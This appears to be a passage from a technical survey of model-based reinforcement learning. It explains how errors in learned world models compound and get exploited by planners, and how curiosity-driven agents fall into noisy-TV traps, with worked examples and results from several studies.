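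Shyam and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that a wrong prediction can help a planner that seeks information. A planner pursuing a task loses reward when it trusts a wrong prediction, but one seeking information ends up somewhere unexpected and records the data the model was missing. They argue that seeking out disagreement therefore also protects later task policies, because it removes model errors that those policies could exploit. In the ant maze, for example, PEG was setting goals inside a solid wall about a fifth of the way through training, and these goals disappeared as the model and the goal-reaching policy improved.

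Replanning also limits the harm from model errors. The agent in *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) uses model-predictive control with a horizon of 20 steps, and scores each plan by its expected task reward plus β times its expected information gain. A false prediction about step 15 does little harm if the real states before then reveal the mistake, because the agent can change its plan.

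These replies work for errors that show up as disagreement within the ensemble, but the reward doesn't lead the planner to places where all the networks make the same wrong prediction. Even when the ensemble is well calibrated, the networks don't learn during an imagined rollout, so a plan can collect the full reward for visiting the same unfamiliar state several times, although the first real visit would use up most of it. Shyam and colleagues saw this with MAX in the row of 50 states, where it planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states when it could have visited many different ones. The problem comes from the shortcut that Sun and colleagues introduced, and it is worst early on, when there is little data.

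Planning far ahead is harder still. Hu and colleagues say PEG's dependence on model rollouts is likely to be a weakness on long tasks. In Shyam and colleagues' ant maze, MAX explored well, but none of the methods could then plan a task with its learned model, even with larger networks and longer training. The researchers attribute this partly to errors that build up over a long plan. An exploring agent can correct such errors with new observations when it arrives, but a policy trained entirely inside the model can't.

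## How model error misleads a planner

A planner compares plans by their predicted outcomes and carries out very few of them. A learned model is always somewhat wrong, and its small one-step errors grow over a long rollout. A planner that searches hard enough tends to choose plans whose outcomes the model overestimates.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a model predicts a robot's position one step ahead to within a centimetre. To predict two steps ahead, it has to start from its own first prediction, which may already be a centimetre off. That error stays about the same size if the robot is on a flat floor, but grows quickly if the robot is balancing on a ridge.

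If two states are a distance d apart and the agent takes the same action in both, the next states are at most L × d apart, where L is the *Lipschitz constant* of the dynamics. Asadi and colleagues (2018) showed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of smoothness is central to multi-step prediction error and to errors in value estimates.

Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, derive the bound in a few lines. Let f be the true dynamics and f̂ the model, and let Eₖ be the distance between the predicted state ŝₖ and the true state sₖ after k steps of the same actions. Adding and subtracting f(ŝₖ, a) gives

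Eₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖f̂(ŝₖ, a) − f(ŝₖ, a)‖ + ‖f(ŝₖ, a) − f(sₖ, a)‖ ≤ e + L × Eₖ

The model's new mistake at this step is at most e, and the true dynamics stretch the old error by at most a factor of L. Since E₀ = 0, the errors after one, two and three steps are at most e, e + Le and e + Le + L²e, and in general

Eₖ ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. If the unit is metres, a one-centimetre error at each step could grow to nearly twelve metres. With L = 1 the bound is 0.5 after 50 steps, and with L = 0.9 it never passes 0.1.

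The bound is a worst case, because errors in different directions can partly cancel. But it also assumes that the one-step error stays below e at every state in the rollout, including imagined states unlike any in the recorded data. Researchers usually measure e on recorded transitions, so the error can exceed the bound when a rollout drifts away from them.

### From wrong states to wrong values

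A planner compares policies by value, and the *simulation lemma* limits how wrong a model's values can be. Let δ be the largest *total-variation distance* between the real and the predicted next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. This is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. If the model gives the swinging door a 60% chance of opening and the truth is 50%, the distance is 0.1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the real value V of any policy and its value V̂ in the model satisfy

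|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1−γ) + γδ / (1−γ)²

A reward error counts once for each step of the effective horizon. A transition error can happen at any of those steps and leave the agent in the wrong state for all the steps after it, so its effect grows with the square of the horizon.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this bound can be useless at long horizons. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.02 and a perfect reward predictor it comes to 198, although no value can exceed 100. The standard proof lets the model misplace a fresh 2% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two distributions instead, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − δ per step, and obtain

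|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1 − γ(1−δ))

This bound is 66 in the same example, and a constructed pair of environments reaches it exactly. So a 2% error per step can, in the worst case, make a model's value estimate off by about two thirds of the attainable value.

The planner's loss can be twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the planner picks. The lemma holds for every policy, including one optimised in the model, because δ is the largest error anywhere. For a learned model, however, δ is unknown, because training measures the average error on recorded transitions, and optimisation can lead the planner far from them.

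### Choosing the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares plans that all have a true value of 0.5, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest one. With 10 plans the highest estimate is about 0.65, and with 1,000 it is about 0.82. Comparing more plans therefore raises the predicted value of the chosen plan, while its true value is still 0.5.

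*Passive error* occurs when the model is wrong about a plan that was chosen for other reasons. *Model exploitation* occurs when a policy or plan is chosen because the model's mistakes give it a high score. *RENEW* (2026) calls model exploitation the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of optimisation by freezing a world model and varying only how much the planner optimised. The planner had to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze from camera images. It started with random action sequences and adjusted them for up to 90 rounds, following the gradient that reduced the predicted distance to a subgoal. The researchers could reset the simulator to exactly the same state, so they could also carry out each plan and measure the real distance.

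Over 720 starting points, the real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 rounds. It was 22.8 after 30 rounds and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two, which Liu and colleagues call optimism, grew from 8.6 to 16.7. If o(a) is the optimism for a plan a, the predicted cost is C(a) − o(a), where C is the real cost, and the direction of each update is

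−∇C(a) + ∇o(a)

A plan's predicted return can rise because the plan improves or because the model becomes more wrong about it. After about 10 rounds, nearly all the predicted improvement came from model error.

The same model was better at ranking plans that had not been optimised against it. At 300 saved states, Liu and colleagues used the model to rank eight recorded action sequences. The correlation with the real ranking was 0.41, and the model picked the best sequence 27% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. With eight plans from the gradient search, the correlation was −0.03 and the model picked the best one 12% of the time. A low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate on the plans a planner selects.

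### The Doom agent and its fireballs

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known case. The agent plays a version of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs. It scores a point for every step it survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

In *World Models* (2018), the researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller of 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary algorithm that kept the longest-surviving controllers.

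In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing during some games. When a fireball did start to form, it moved in a way that extinguished the fireball, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest this happened because the controller could read the model's hidden state, much like a player with access to the game engine's memory, and because its movements led to situations unlike the randomly played games the model had learned from. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes the episode.

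Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random its sampled predictions are.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures were no better than random play. The gap between 2,086 in the model and 193 in the real game is mostly passive error rather than exploitation. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any controller would have got a near-perfect score and there was nothing to learn. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because they depended on particular movements that the search had found.

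Raising the temperature made such tricks unreliable, and at 1.15 the controller did better in reality than in the model. Too much randomness, however, made the game too hard to learn. Scores in the model only fall as the temperature rises, so they can't be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. Finding it required testing the controllers in the real game.

### Reversed rankings

A more accurate model might seem to solve the problem. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that, in one precise sense, it can't. They call two transition models T and T′ exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

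J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

where J_T(π) is the value of π under T. In other words, reality prefers one policy and the learned model prefers the other.

Suppose the robot's right corridor leads to the dock nine times in ten, but the model, trained on one unlucky trip, predicts the store room every time. Always going right is worth 0.98 in reality and 0 in the model. Always going left is worth 0.94 in both, if the model predicts the door correctly. The ranking is reversed, so the pair is exploitable by this definition, although no policy has an inflated score. The definition is broader than the usual meaning of exploitation because it also covers the deadlock in which a planner underrates a corridor and so never tries it again.

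The proof can be pictured with two maps, one for the real environment and one for the model, on which each point is a policy and the height of the ground is that policy's value. Suppose that at some point the steepest way uphill is north on the real map and east on the model's. A small step north-west then climbs on the real map and descends on the model's, so the new policy is better than the old one in reality but worse according to the model. This can be avoided only if the steepest way uphill is the same on both maps everywhere, and then all policies are in the same order on both maps. Bhamidipaty and colleagues extend this argument from a small region to the whole policy space using the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities.

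A model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or gives them all the same value. This holds for any set of policies that contains every small variation of at least one of its members. That includes the set of all policies, the set of nearly deterministic ones, and the set of those within a fixed distance of the best, so restricting a planner to good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

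Bhamidipaty and colleagues modelled their definition of model exploitation on one for *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote but badly on what they wanted. Their definition compares two transition models under one reward function, instead of two reward functions in one environment. Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the real environment and writing a reward that favours the policy the model wrongly preferred, but some cases of reward hacking can't be turned into model exploitation. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, two reward functions can disagree about the best button, but no error about where the buttons lead can change their ranking.

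The theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that a planner will find it or that the difference will matter. A reversal between two policies whose values differ by a millionth counts as much as a disastrous one. The theorem also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, which excludes most robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give no general rule for finite sets of policies. They use an example to show that a guarantee known for reward functions fails for transition models, but every possible model in that example ranks the three policies the same way, so none could mislead a planner.

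### The safe horizon

A more useful question is how far ahead a planner can look before large reversals become possible. Bhamidipaty and colleagues count a reversal only if both differences in value exceed a tolerance ε. Starting from Lobel and Parr's bound, they show that for rewards between 0 and 1 no such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

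With ε = 1, the first term under the root disappears and H = 1 + 1/√δ. A one-step error of δ = 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101, so the error has to be 100 times smaller for the planner to look about ten times as far ahead. Dreamer 4's effective horizon of about 333 steps would require a one-step error of about 0.000009.

These figures depend on how much return a designer is willing to lose. The square-root rule is strict partly because it uses the same tolerance at every horizon. A tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the highest possible return at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance is always a tenth of the highest possible return, the same bound gives H = 1 + 0.111/δ, which is 12 for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001.

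The bound is exact for the worst pair of models, but most pairs produce smaller reversals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared it with small three-state examples at γ = 0.9. In one, the model misplaced up to 81% of the probability, and the largest reversal was 0.66, while the bound allowed 8.79. In another, they blended the real transitions with 30% uniform noise to make a model with an error of 0.14, and it ranked all the policies they compared correctly.

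A bigger practical difficulty is that δ is a maximum. The robot's model has an error of 0.9 in the right corridor, which gives a safe horizon of about 2 for the whole building, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how accuracy and horizon trade off than for choosing a real planner's horizon.

### Short rollouts that end in a learned value

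The obvious remedy is to stop before the errors have grown, as MBPO does by branching rollouts of k steps from recorded states. Janner and colleagues tried to justify this with a bound, but their first version was best with no model steps at all. Let ε_π be the total-variation distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data. Each additional model step lets the agent use its current policy instead of the old one for that step. After dividing out a common factor, this improves the bound by at most ε_π but also worsens it by ε_m + 2ε_π, where ε_m is the model's error on the old data and 2ε_π is a pessimistic allowance for how much worse the model gets as the policy changes.

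They then measured how much worse it really gets. Error did rise as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly for models trained on more data. If ε_m′ is the model's error under the current policy, their revised bound favours a further step after k steps whenever

γᵏ ε_π > ε_m′

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the bound justifies rollouts of 69 steps at a model error of 0.05 and 11 steps at 0.09. At 0.1, the agent does better without the model. The bound supports using shorter rollouts when the model is less accurate, but Janner and colleagues did not use it to set their rollout lengths. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt its rollouts accordingly.

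Short rollouts can miss rewards that come later. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) confirms that branching greatly reduces the error in predicted return, but shows that the shortest rollouts produce a policy that ignores future rewards. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a planner that adds up predicted rewards over three steps takes the path with more reward in those steps and misses a reward of 10 just beyond them.

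A learned value at the end of the rollout fixes this, as in TD-MPC2 and Dreamer, and Rawat notes that MBPO's critic serves the same purpose. Foffano and colleagues guided their model with *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average. On four simulated control tasks, advantage guidance led to faster learning and higher scores than reward guidance.

The critic can also be wrong. When it trains on imagined rollouts, it learns the model's errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a policy trained this way can keep the model's biases even if it never uses the model again.

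### Ensembles and replanning

An ensemble makes it harder for a policy to rely on any one network's mistake. MBPO picks one of seven networks at random for each prediction, so a policy that needs a mistake made by only one network three times in a row gets it in about one rollout in 343. Like the disagreement reward, this fails where all the networks share a mistake. Some planners also subtract a penalty for disagreement between the networks from the predicted reward.

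Janner and colleagues conclude that ensembles and short rollouts together are enough to prevent a policy from exploiting the model's errors. They tested this on simulated control tasks in which the agent keeps collecting data, so when a policy relies on a false prediction, it soon generates data that corrects the model. An agent like Dreamer 4 learns from fixed recordings, so its model's errors aren't corrected this way.

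Replanning gives some of the same protection within a single episode. *Dream-MPC* compared predicted with actual returns on a task where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs of ten episodes each. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to a short horizon and a new plan at every step. The comparison covers only one task, and the paper acknowledges that its models may be less accurate on others.

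### Predicting several steps at once

Errors compound because a model receives its own predictions as input. Song and colleagues avoid this by training a model to predict, in a single pass, all the states that result from the current latent state and a chunk of several actions. Its error grew much more slowly with the number of steps than that of a one-step model fed its own output.

Prediction error still grew with the length of the prediction. Performance was best with chunks of two or four steps and got worse at five, because predicting far ahead is hard even when the model isn't fed its own predictions. Song and colleagues' agent beat TD-MPC2 on most of 19 simulated humanoid tasks and needed about half the training time, but reduced compounding of errors may not be the main reason. When they kept the policy that outputs chunks but went back to a one-step model, the score on the walking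 task fell from 954 to 22. They attribute the drop to unstable gradients, which have to pass back through every step of a rollout, but the test can't separate that problem from prediction error.

Foffano and colleagues generate whole segments with a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and refines all the steps together. This also avoids feeding predictions back into the model, but it takes so much computation that segments have to be short. They therefore needed advantages to account for what happens after a segment ends.

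### Latent prediction

Predicting in a latent state can also slow the growth of error, because the model doesn't have to get every detail of the observation right. *SkyJEPA* (2026) tested this on models of a quadrotor drone. It compared each model's error over a full rollout with its one-step error, where each prediction starts from the true past states. The rollout error of a baseline without latent dynamics grew to more than twice its one-step error, while the latent model's rollout error stayed much closer to its one-step error.

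This evidence concerns only passive error. The Doom model and the maze model that Liu and colleagues froze both predicted in a latent state, and optimisation exploited errors in both.

### Searching less

A planner can also optimise less, which gives it less chance to exploit the model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained a separate network on recorded trajectories to propose action sequences that lead from the current state towards a given goal, and used the frozen model only to choose among them. Picking the best of 100 proposals, with no further optimisation, ended at a real distance of 20.2 from the goal. The best result from gradient search, across all the lengths they tested, was 22.8.

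The same change helped with the longer-range subgoals that the planner generates. The share of subgoals inside the maze's walls fell from 2.3% with gradient search to 0.3% with proposals. A few rounds of optimisation can still help if a penalty keeps each plan close to the original proposal.

Planning this way is limited because the proposals resemble the recorded data. The gradient search could find an unrecorded route by chance, but a planner restricted to proposals depends on the data including useful routes.

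## How model error misleads a curious agent

A planner can work well despite a lot of model error, because an error hurts it only when it changes which plan scores highest. Suppose a robot's model is badly wrong about a staircase, but every plan that uses the staircase scores poorly for other reasons. The robot never goes there, so the error does no harm.

An agent rewarded for prediction error will go to a staircase, for example, if its model makes poor predictions there. This works well if a few visits are enough to correct the model. But some errors remain however much data the agent collects, and the agent can keep earning reward by staying where they occur.

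### A coin and a lamp

Suppose the robot finds two buttons at its junction. One always turns on a lamp, and the other flips a fair coin in a glass box. For each button, the model predicts a number, where 1 means lamp on or heads and 0 means lamp off or tails.

The best prediction for the coin is 0.5. It misses by 0.5 whichever side comes up, so its squared error is 0.25 on every flip. Predicting 0.6 would be worse, at 0.26 on average. The best prediction for the lamp is 1, which has an error of 0.

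Suppose a model learns these predictions by averaging all the outcomes so far, counting its starting guess as two extra outcomes. The error columns below are for one such model with a starting guess of 0.5. The disagreement columns are for an ensemble of five such models, which start from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and each train on their own random resample of the records. All figures are averages over many repetitions.

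| Presses of each button | Error, lamp | Error, coin | Disagreement, lamp | Disagreement, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 98 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.00003 | 0.002 |

An agent rewarded with raw prediction error prefers the coin almost at once. After 98 presses, the coin gives it about 2,500 times as much reward as the lamp, and the ratio keeps growing.

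Disagreement falls towards zero for both buttons, but more slowly for the coin, because resamples of random outcomes differ, whereas resamples of a constant outcome are identical. The agent's extra interest in the coin is partly justified, since it takes more presses to learn that a coin is fair than to learn that a lamp always lights. The agent leaves the coin once disagreement is higher elsewhere.

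Learning progress, added up over all the presses, is the starting error minus the final error. That comes to 0.25 for the lamp and about zero for the coin, as a designer would want. But learning progress is hard to measure. The obvious method is to train the model on an outcome and check how much its error on that outcome falls. Suppose the first eight flips gave four heads and four tails, so the model predicts 0.5. The ninth is heads. Training moves the prediction to 0.545, and the error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.207. The agent receives a reward of 0.043, although the prediction was perfect before and is now slightly worse. The ninth press of the lamp gives it only 0.0017. In this example the false gain shrinks as flips accumulate, but a neural network trained with a fixed step size keeps moving towards the latest outcome, so it can keep producing false gains.

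A planner with the same model ignores the coin. Neither heads nor tails brings the dock closer, so pressing the button only delays the trip by one step, which cuts its value from 0.94 to 0.85.

### A television in a maze

The usual version of this problem replaces the coin with a television that shows something unpredictable. In a 2018 study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. They found no sign of the problem in the games, so they built a test for it.

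Burda and colleagues used a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. The agent could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Without curiosity, it never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a TV to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, whether the agent measured error in random features or in the inverse-dynamics features of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

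Inverse-dynamics features were meant to filter out noise that the agent's actions don't affect, such as leaves moving in a breeze. But here the agent changes the TV channel. A change of picture reveals which action it took, so training encourages the encoder to represent the picture.

The same study points out that a weak model or poor training can also leave a lasting error, so the trap doesn't require true randomness. But better learning alone would not remove the trap. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse an agent that forecasts ideally, updating its beliefs by exact probability calculations. It operates a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting reveals whether the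 alarm will ever ring but switches off the display. The display answers button presses with partly random digits and colours, but the agent already knows the rule behind it, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing.

The first observation is equally surprising either way. After that, the live display gives one bit of surprise every second step, while the dark one gives none. An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore chooses to play, for any discount factor below 1. Unless the alarm rings, the agent never learns whether it will. Viteri and colleagues also prove that total information gain, without discounting, always favours better exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds. Improving the forecast therefore doesn't fix the problem, which lies in what surprisal measures.

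### Subtracting the noise floor

A direct remedy is to estimate how much error will remain after training and reward only the excess. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, arrive at this by asking for the largest total improvement on everything the agent has visited. They add up the fall in error on each recorded transition over every later training step. The intermediate errors cancel, and each visit contributes

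r = (error at the time of the visit) − (error at the end of training)

The agent can't know the second term in advance, so a small network, the *critic*, learns to predict it. After each step, the world model trains on the new observation, and the critic trains to predict the error that remains. For the coin, the critic's estimate settles near 0.25 and the reward falls to about zero. For the lamp, the estimate falls towards zero and the reward is whatever error is left. Rewarding raw prediction error is the special case in which the noise floor is always zero. One-step progress uses the error after a single update as the floor, which causes the false gain.

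The test environment is a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The model has to predict the pattern from the cell's row and column. For a random pattern, its best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives a distance of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07, from the true pattern. Each agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measured the model's error on the learnable half, averaged over five seeds.

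| Reward | Final error, learnable half | Share of last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on the pattern | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| RND on the position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95% |

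The agent rewarded with raw error moved into the noisy half and stayed there, so its model of the learnable half was no better than a guess of 0.5 for every pixel. The two results for random network distillation (RND) show that its resistance to noise depends on its input. If the observation itself is random, every visit gives the predictor a new input, so its error stays high.

The critic's estimate of the error floor for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true value after 400 steps, long before the world model had finished learning. Predicting how hard a cell is was much easier than predicting what it shows. If the critic sets the floor too low, the agent keeps returning to the cell, and the extra data corrects the estimate. An estimate that is too high is harder to correct, because it leaves the cell with no reward to draw the agent back. In this experiment 30% of moves were random,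 which would occasionally return the agent to such cells.

The time an agent spent in the learnable half explains its error less well than one might expect. The agent rewarded for low visit counts spent 59% of its last steps there but did much worse than an agent moving at random. A version of Curiosity-Critic that kept a separate estimate for each cell spent only 32% there and reached an error of 1.91. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to time lost in the noisy half, but the random agent spent more time there.

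The grid also makes the critic's task easy. The noise fills whole columns and the critic receives the column as an input, so what it learns from a few visits applies to hundreds of cells. With camera images, it would have to learn which parts of a scene are unpredictable. The agents' movements were perfectly predictable, so the model learned what each cell looks like and no dynamics. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that random moves are a strong baseline because the grid has no obstacles and the learnable half is next to the start. They also left out ensembles, saying that their comparison covers only rewards that need a single world model, so the experiment can't show whether a learned floor works better than ensemble disagreement.

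### Predicting the model's previous error

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, keep learning progress as the reward but change how the agent measures it. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), updates the dynamics model f at regular intervals. A second network, the *error model* g, learns to predict how large the error was before the latest update. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′, f(o, a))

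where o is the current observation, o′ is the next one, and MSE is the mean squared error. For the coin, g predicts log 0.25, the current error is also 0.25, and the reward is zero. The false gain disappears because the model has not yet trained on the flip that the agent uses to score it. The logarithm makes the reward depend on relative improvement, so cutting an error from 0.2 to 0.1 earns the same 0.69 as cutting it from 0.002 to 0.001.

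Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is at least a constant times the information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. A small reward guarantees a small gain, but a large reward can come with a small gain too, so the transition with the higher reward may have the lower gain.

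The proof also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the model's parameters affect the likelihood of the data only through the mean squared error. Random photographs on a screen are not Gaussian noise. The theorem averages the old error over every parameter setting the agent considered possible, while the error model averages the recent errors of a single network. Hou and colleagues say that the analysis is difficult without the Gaussian assumption and rely on experiments where it does not hold.

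The main exploration test used a 3D maze with three rooms, 2,176 positions and no task reward, and ran each method with ten seeds. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most positions in both noisy versions, 1,434 and 1,340 respectively. In the version without noise, a method that rewards distance from everything seen in the episode visited the most, 1,276. Averaged over the three versions, LPM visited 1,348 positions, 7.6% more than the next-best method.

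A smaller test, in which a car explores a valley, included an ensemble. The ensemble's coverage fell from 91% of the states without noise to 61% with it, while LPM's fell from 77% to 67%. Scores with noise varied by 5 to 15 points between the five seeds, so LPM's lead there is uncertain. The ensemble's drop is more interesting, since disagreement should fade on noise in the long run. It fits the coin table, where disagreement was still five times as high for the coin as for the lamp after eight presses.

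LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons on Atari games with and without added noise. When idle actions produced random photographs in Space Invaders, LPM lost 3.9% of its score, while the method that scored highest without noise lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM scored within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

### Reward that runs out too early

An intrinsic reward can also mislead an agent when it fades, as intended, in places the agent has already visited. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, describe an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It happens to enter the west maze first, and the reward for new places leads it halfway through. A few random moves then take it into the east maze, which is just as new, and it explores that one completely. The rest of the west maze remains unexplored, but the agent has already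 used up the reward along the path to it.

In principle, the agent's value function should lead it back. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away has a discounted value of 0.61 at the start. But a neural network that has trained on the east maze for a long time tends to forget what it learned in the west, and the agent would have to find the path again with no reward along it. Ecoffet and colleagues call this *detachment*. The problem can also occur in a single place. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), an agent that keeps returning to the edge of known territory can exhaust the reward there before it takes the actions that lead beyond it.

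One remedy is to let the reward grow back, as the bonus in Dyna-Q+ does. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) object in *First return, then explore* that the agent could then keep repeating the same cycle. Another remedy is to keep training on old stored experience, but the store would have to be very large to still contain the abandoned path.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has found, grouping similar ones into cells and recording how to reach each cell. On Atari, for instance, it forms cells by shrinking each frame to 11 × 8 pixels with a few levels of grey. It repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. A later phase trains a policy to carry out the best recorded routes reliably. This policy scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,618, and 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing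 under the same rules.

These results don't isolate detachment, because returning before exploring also solves a second problem, *derailment*, in which an agent's random exploratory moves stop it from reaching a distant state it has already visited. On a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf, a curious agent with the same cells never earned the task reward in a billion frames. In most runs it discovered how to grasp the object but rarely managed it again, even though grasping still carried some of the highest intrinsic reward available.

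The main versions of Go-Explore return to a cell by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which a physical robot can't do. Restoring can also produce useless routes. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a busy highway. If it can save its position after every lucky step, it will find a way straight through the traffic that no policy could repeat, and overlook the footbridge. They therefore built a version that returns with a learned policy, and it scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames. PEG, a planner that sets its own goals, similarly travels to a chosen goal before it starts to explore.

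### Curiosity that competes with the task

Curiosity can also reduce an agent's task reward when its model's only flaw is a lack of experience. Suppose the dock is ten steps away and worth 1, and a corridor of 30 unfamiliar rooms, each with a bonus of 0.1, lies in the other direction. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about 0.91 for the dock and 2.6 for the corridor, so the agent takes the corridor even though the dock was easy to find. The bonuses will fade, but by then the agent has used its steps on rooms unrelated to the task.

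Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, measured how often this matters by comparing a standard learner with the same learner plus an RND bonus on 61 Atari games. The learner with the bonus outscored the standard one with a probability of 0.49, so on average the bonus made no difference. It helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where reward is rare, and hurt in James Bond. The Montezuma's Revenge result is consistent with the nine-room maze, where the agent needed the bonus to find any reward at all.

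Adjusting the bonus's weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight differs between games, often changes during training, and is hard to guess. For example, a large bonus did better than a small one in James Bond, even though the game is considered easy to explore.

Chen and Hong's team replaced the fixed weight with a constraint, in a method called EIPO. The agent may pursue curiosity as long as it earns as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so EIPO trains one alongside as a stand-in, and the exploring policy maximises

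(1 + α) × r_extrinsic + r_intrinsic

α rises, giving the task more weight, when the exploring policy earns less task reward than the other policy, and falls when it earns more. EIPO outscored the learner without a bonus with a probability of 0.65, and it beat RND even in games where the researchers had tuned RND's weight separately. α rose over time in most games but fell in some, so a fixed schedule that phases out curiosity would have been wrong for those games. EIPO also outscored such a schedule, with a probability of 0.59.

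Another approach is to train two policies, one that explores and one that learns the task from the explorer's data. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) found that in two environments with sparse rewards, this method needed fewer interactions than a single policy and was less sensitive to the size of the intrinsic reward and how quickly it faded. The task policy can become unstable if the explorer's behaviour differs too much from its own, so they tested penalties that keep the two policies close.

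Chen and colleagues adapted this idea to Atari with such a penalty and found no gain over their RND baseline. In the games where RND helps most, the adapted method had a mean normalised score of 1.5, against 385 for RND. This is probably because the task policy learns almost nothing in those games until it finds a reward, and an explorer that has to stay close to that policy can't get far enough to find one. These results are only weak evidence about the version without the penalty.

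EIPO limits how much task reward an agent gives up for curiosity, but it can't turn a poor intrinsic reward into a useful one. When Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the prediction error of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the gains were less consistent. They could not tell whether the new reward was worse or EIPO's settings, which they had chosen for RND, did not suit it.

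## Whether uncertainty should be rewarded or penalized

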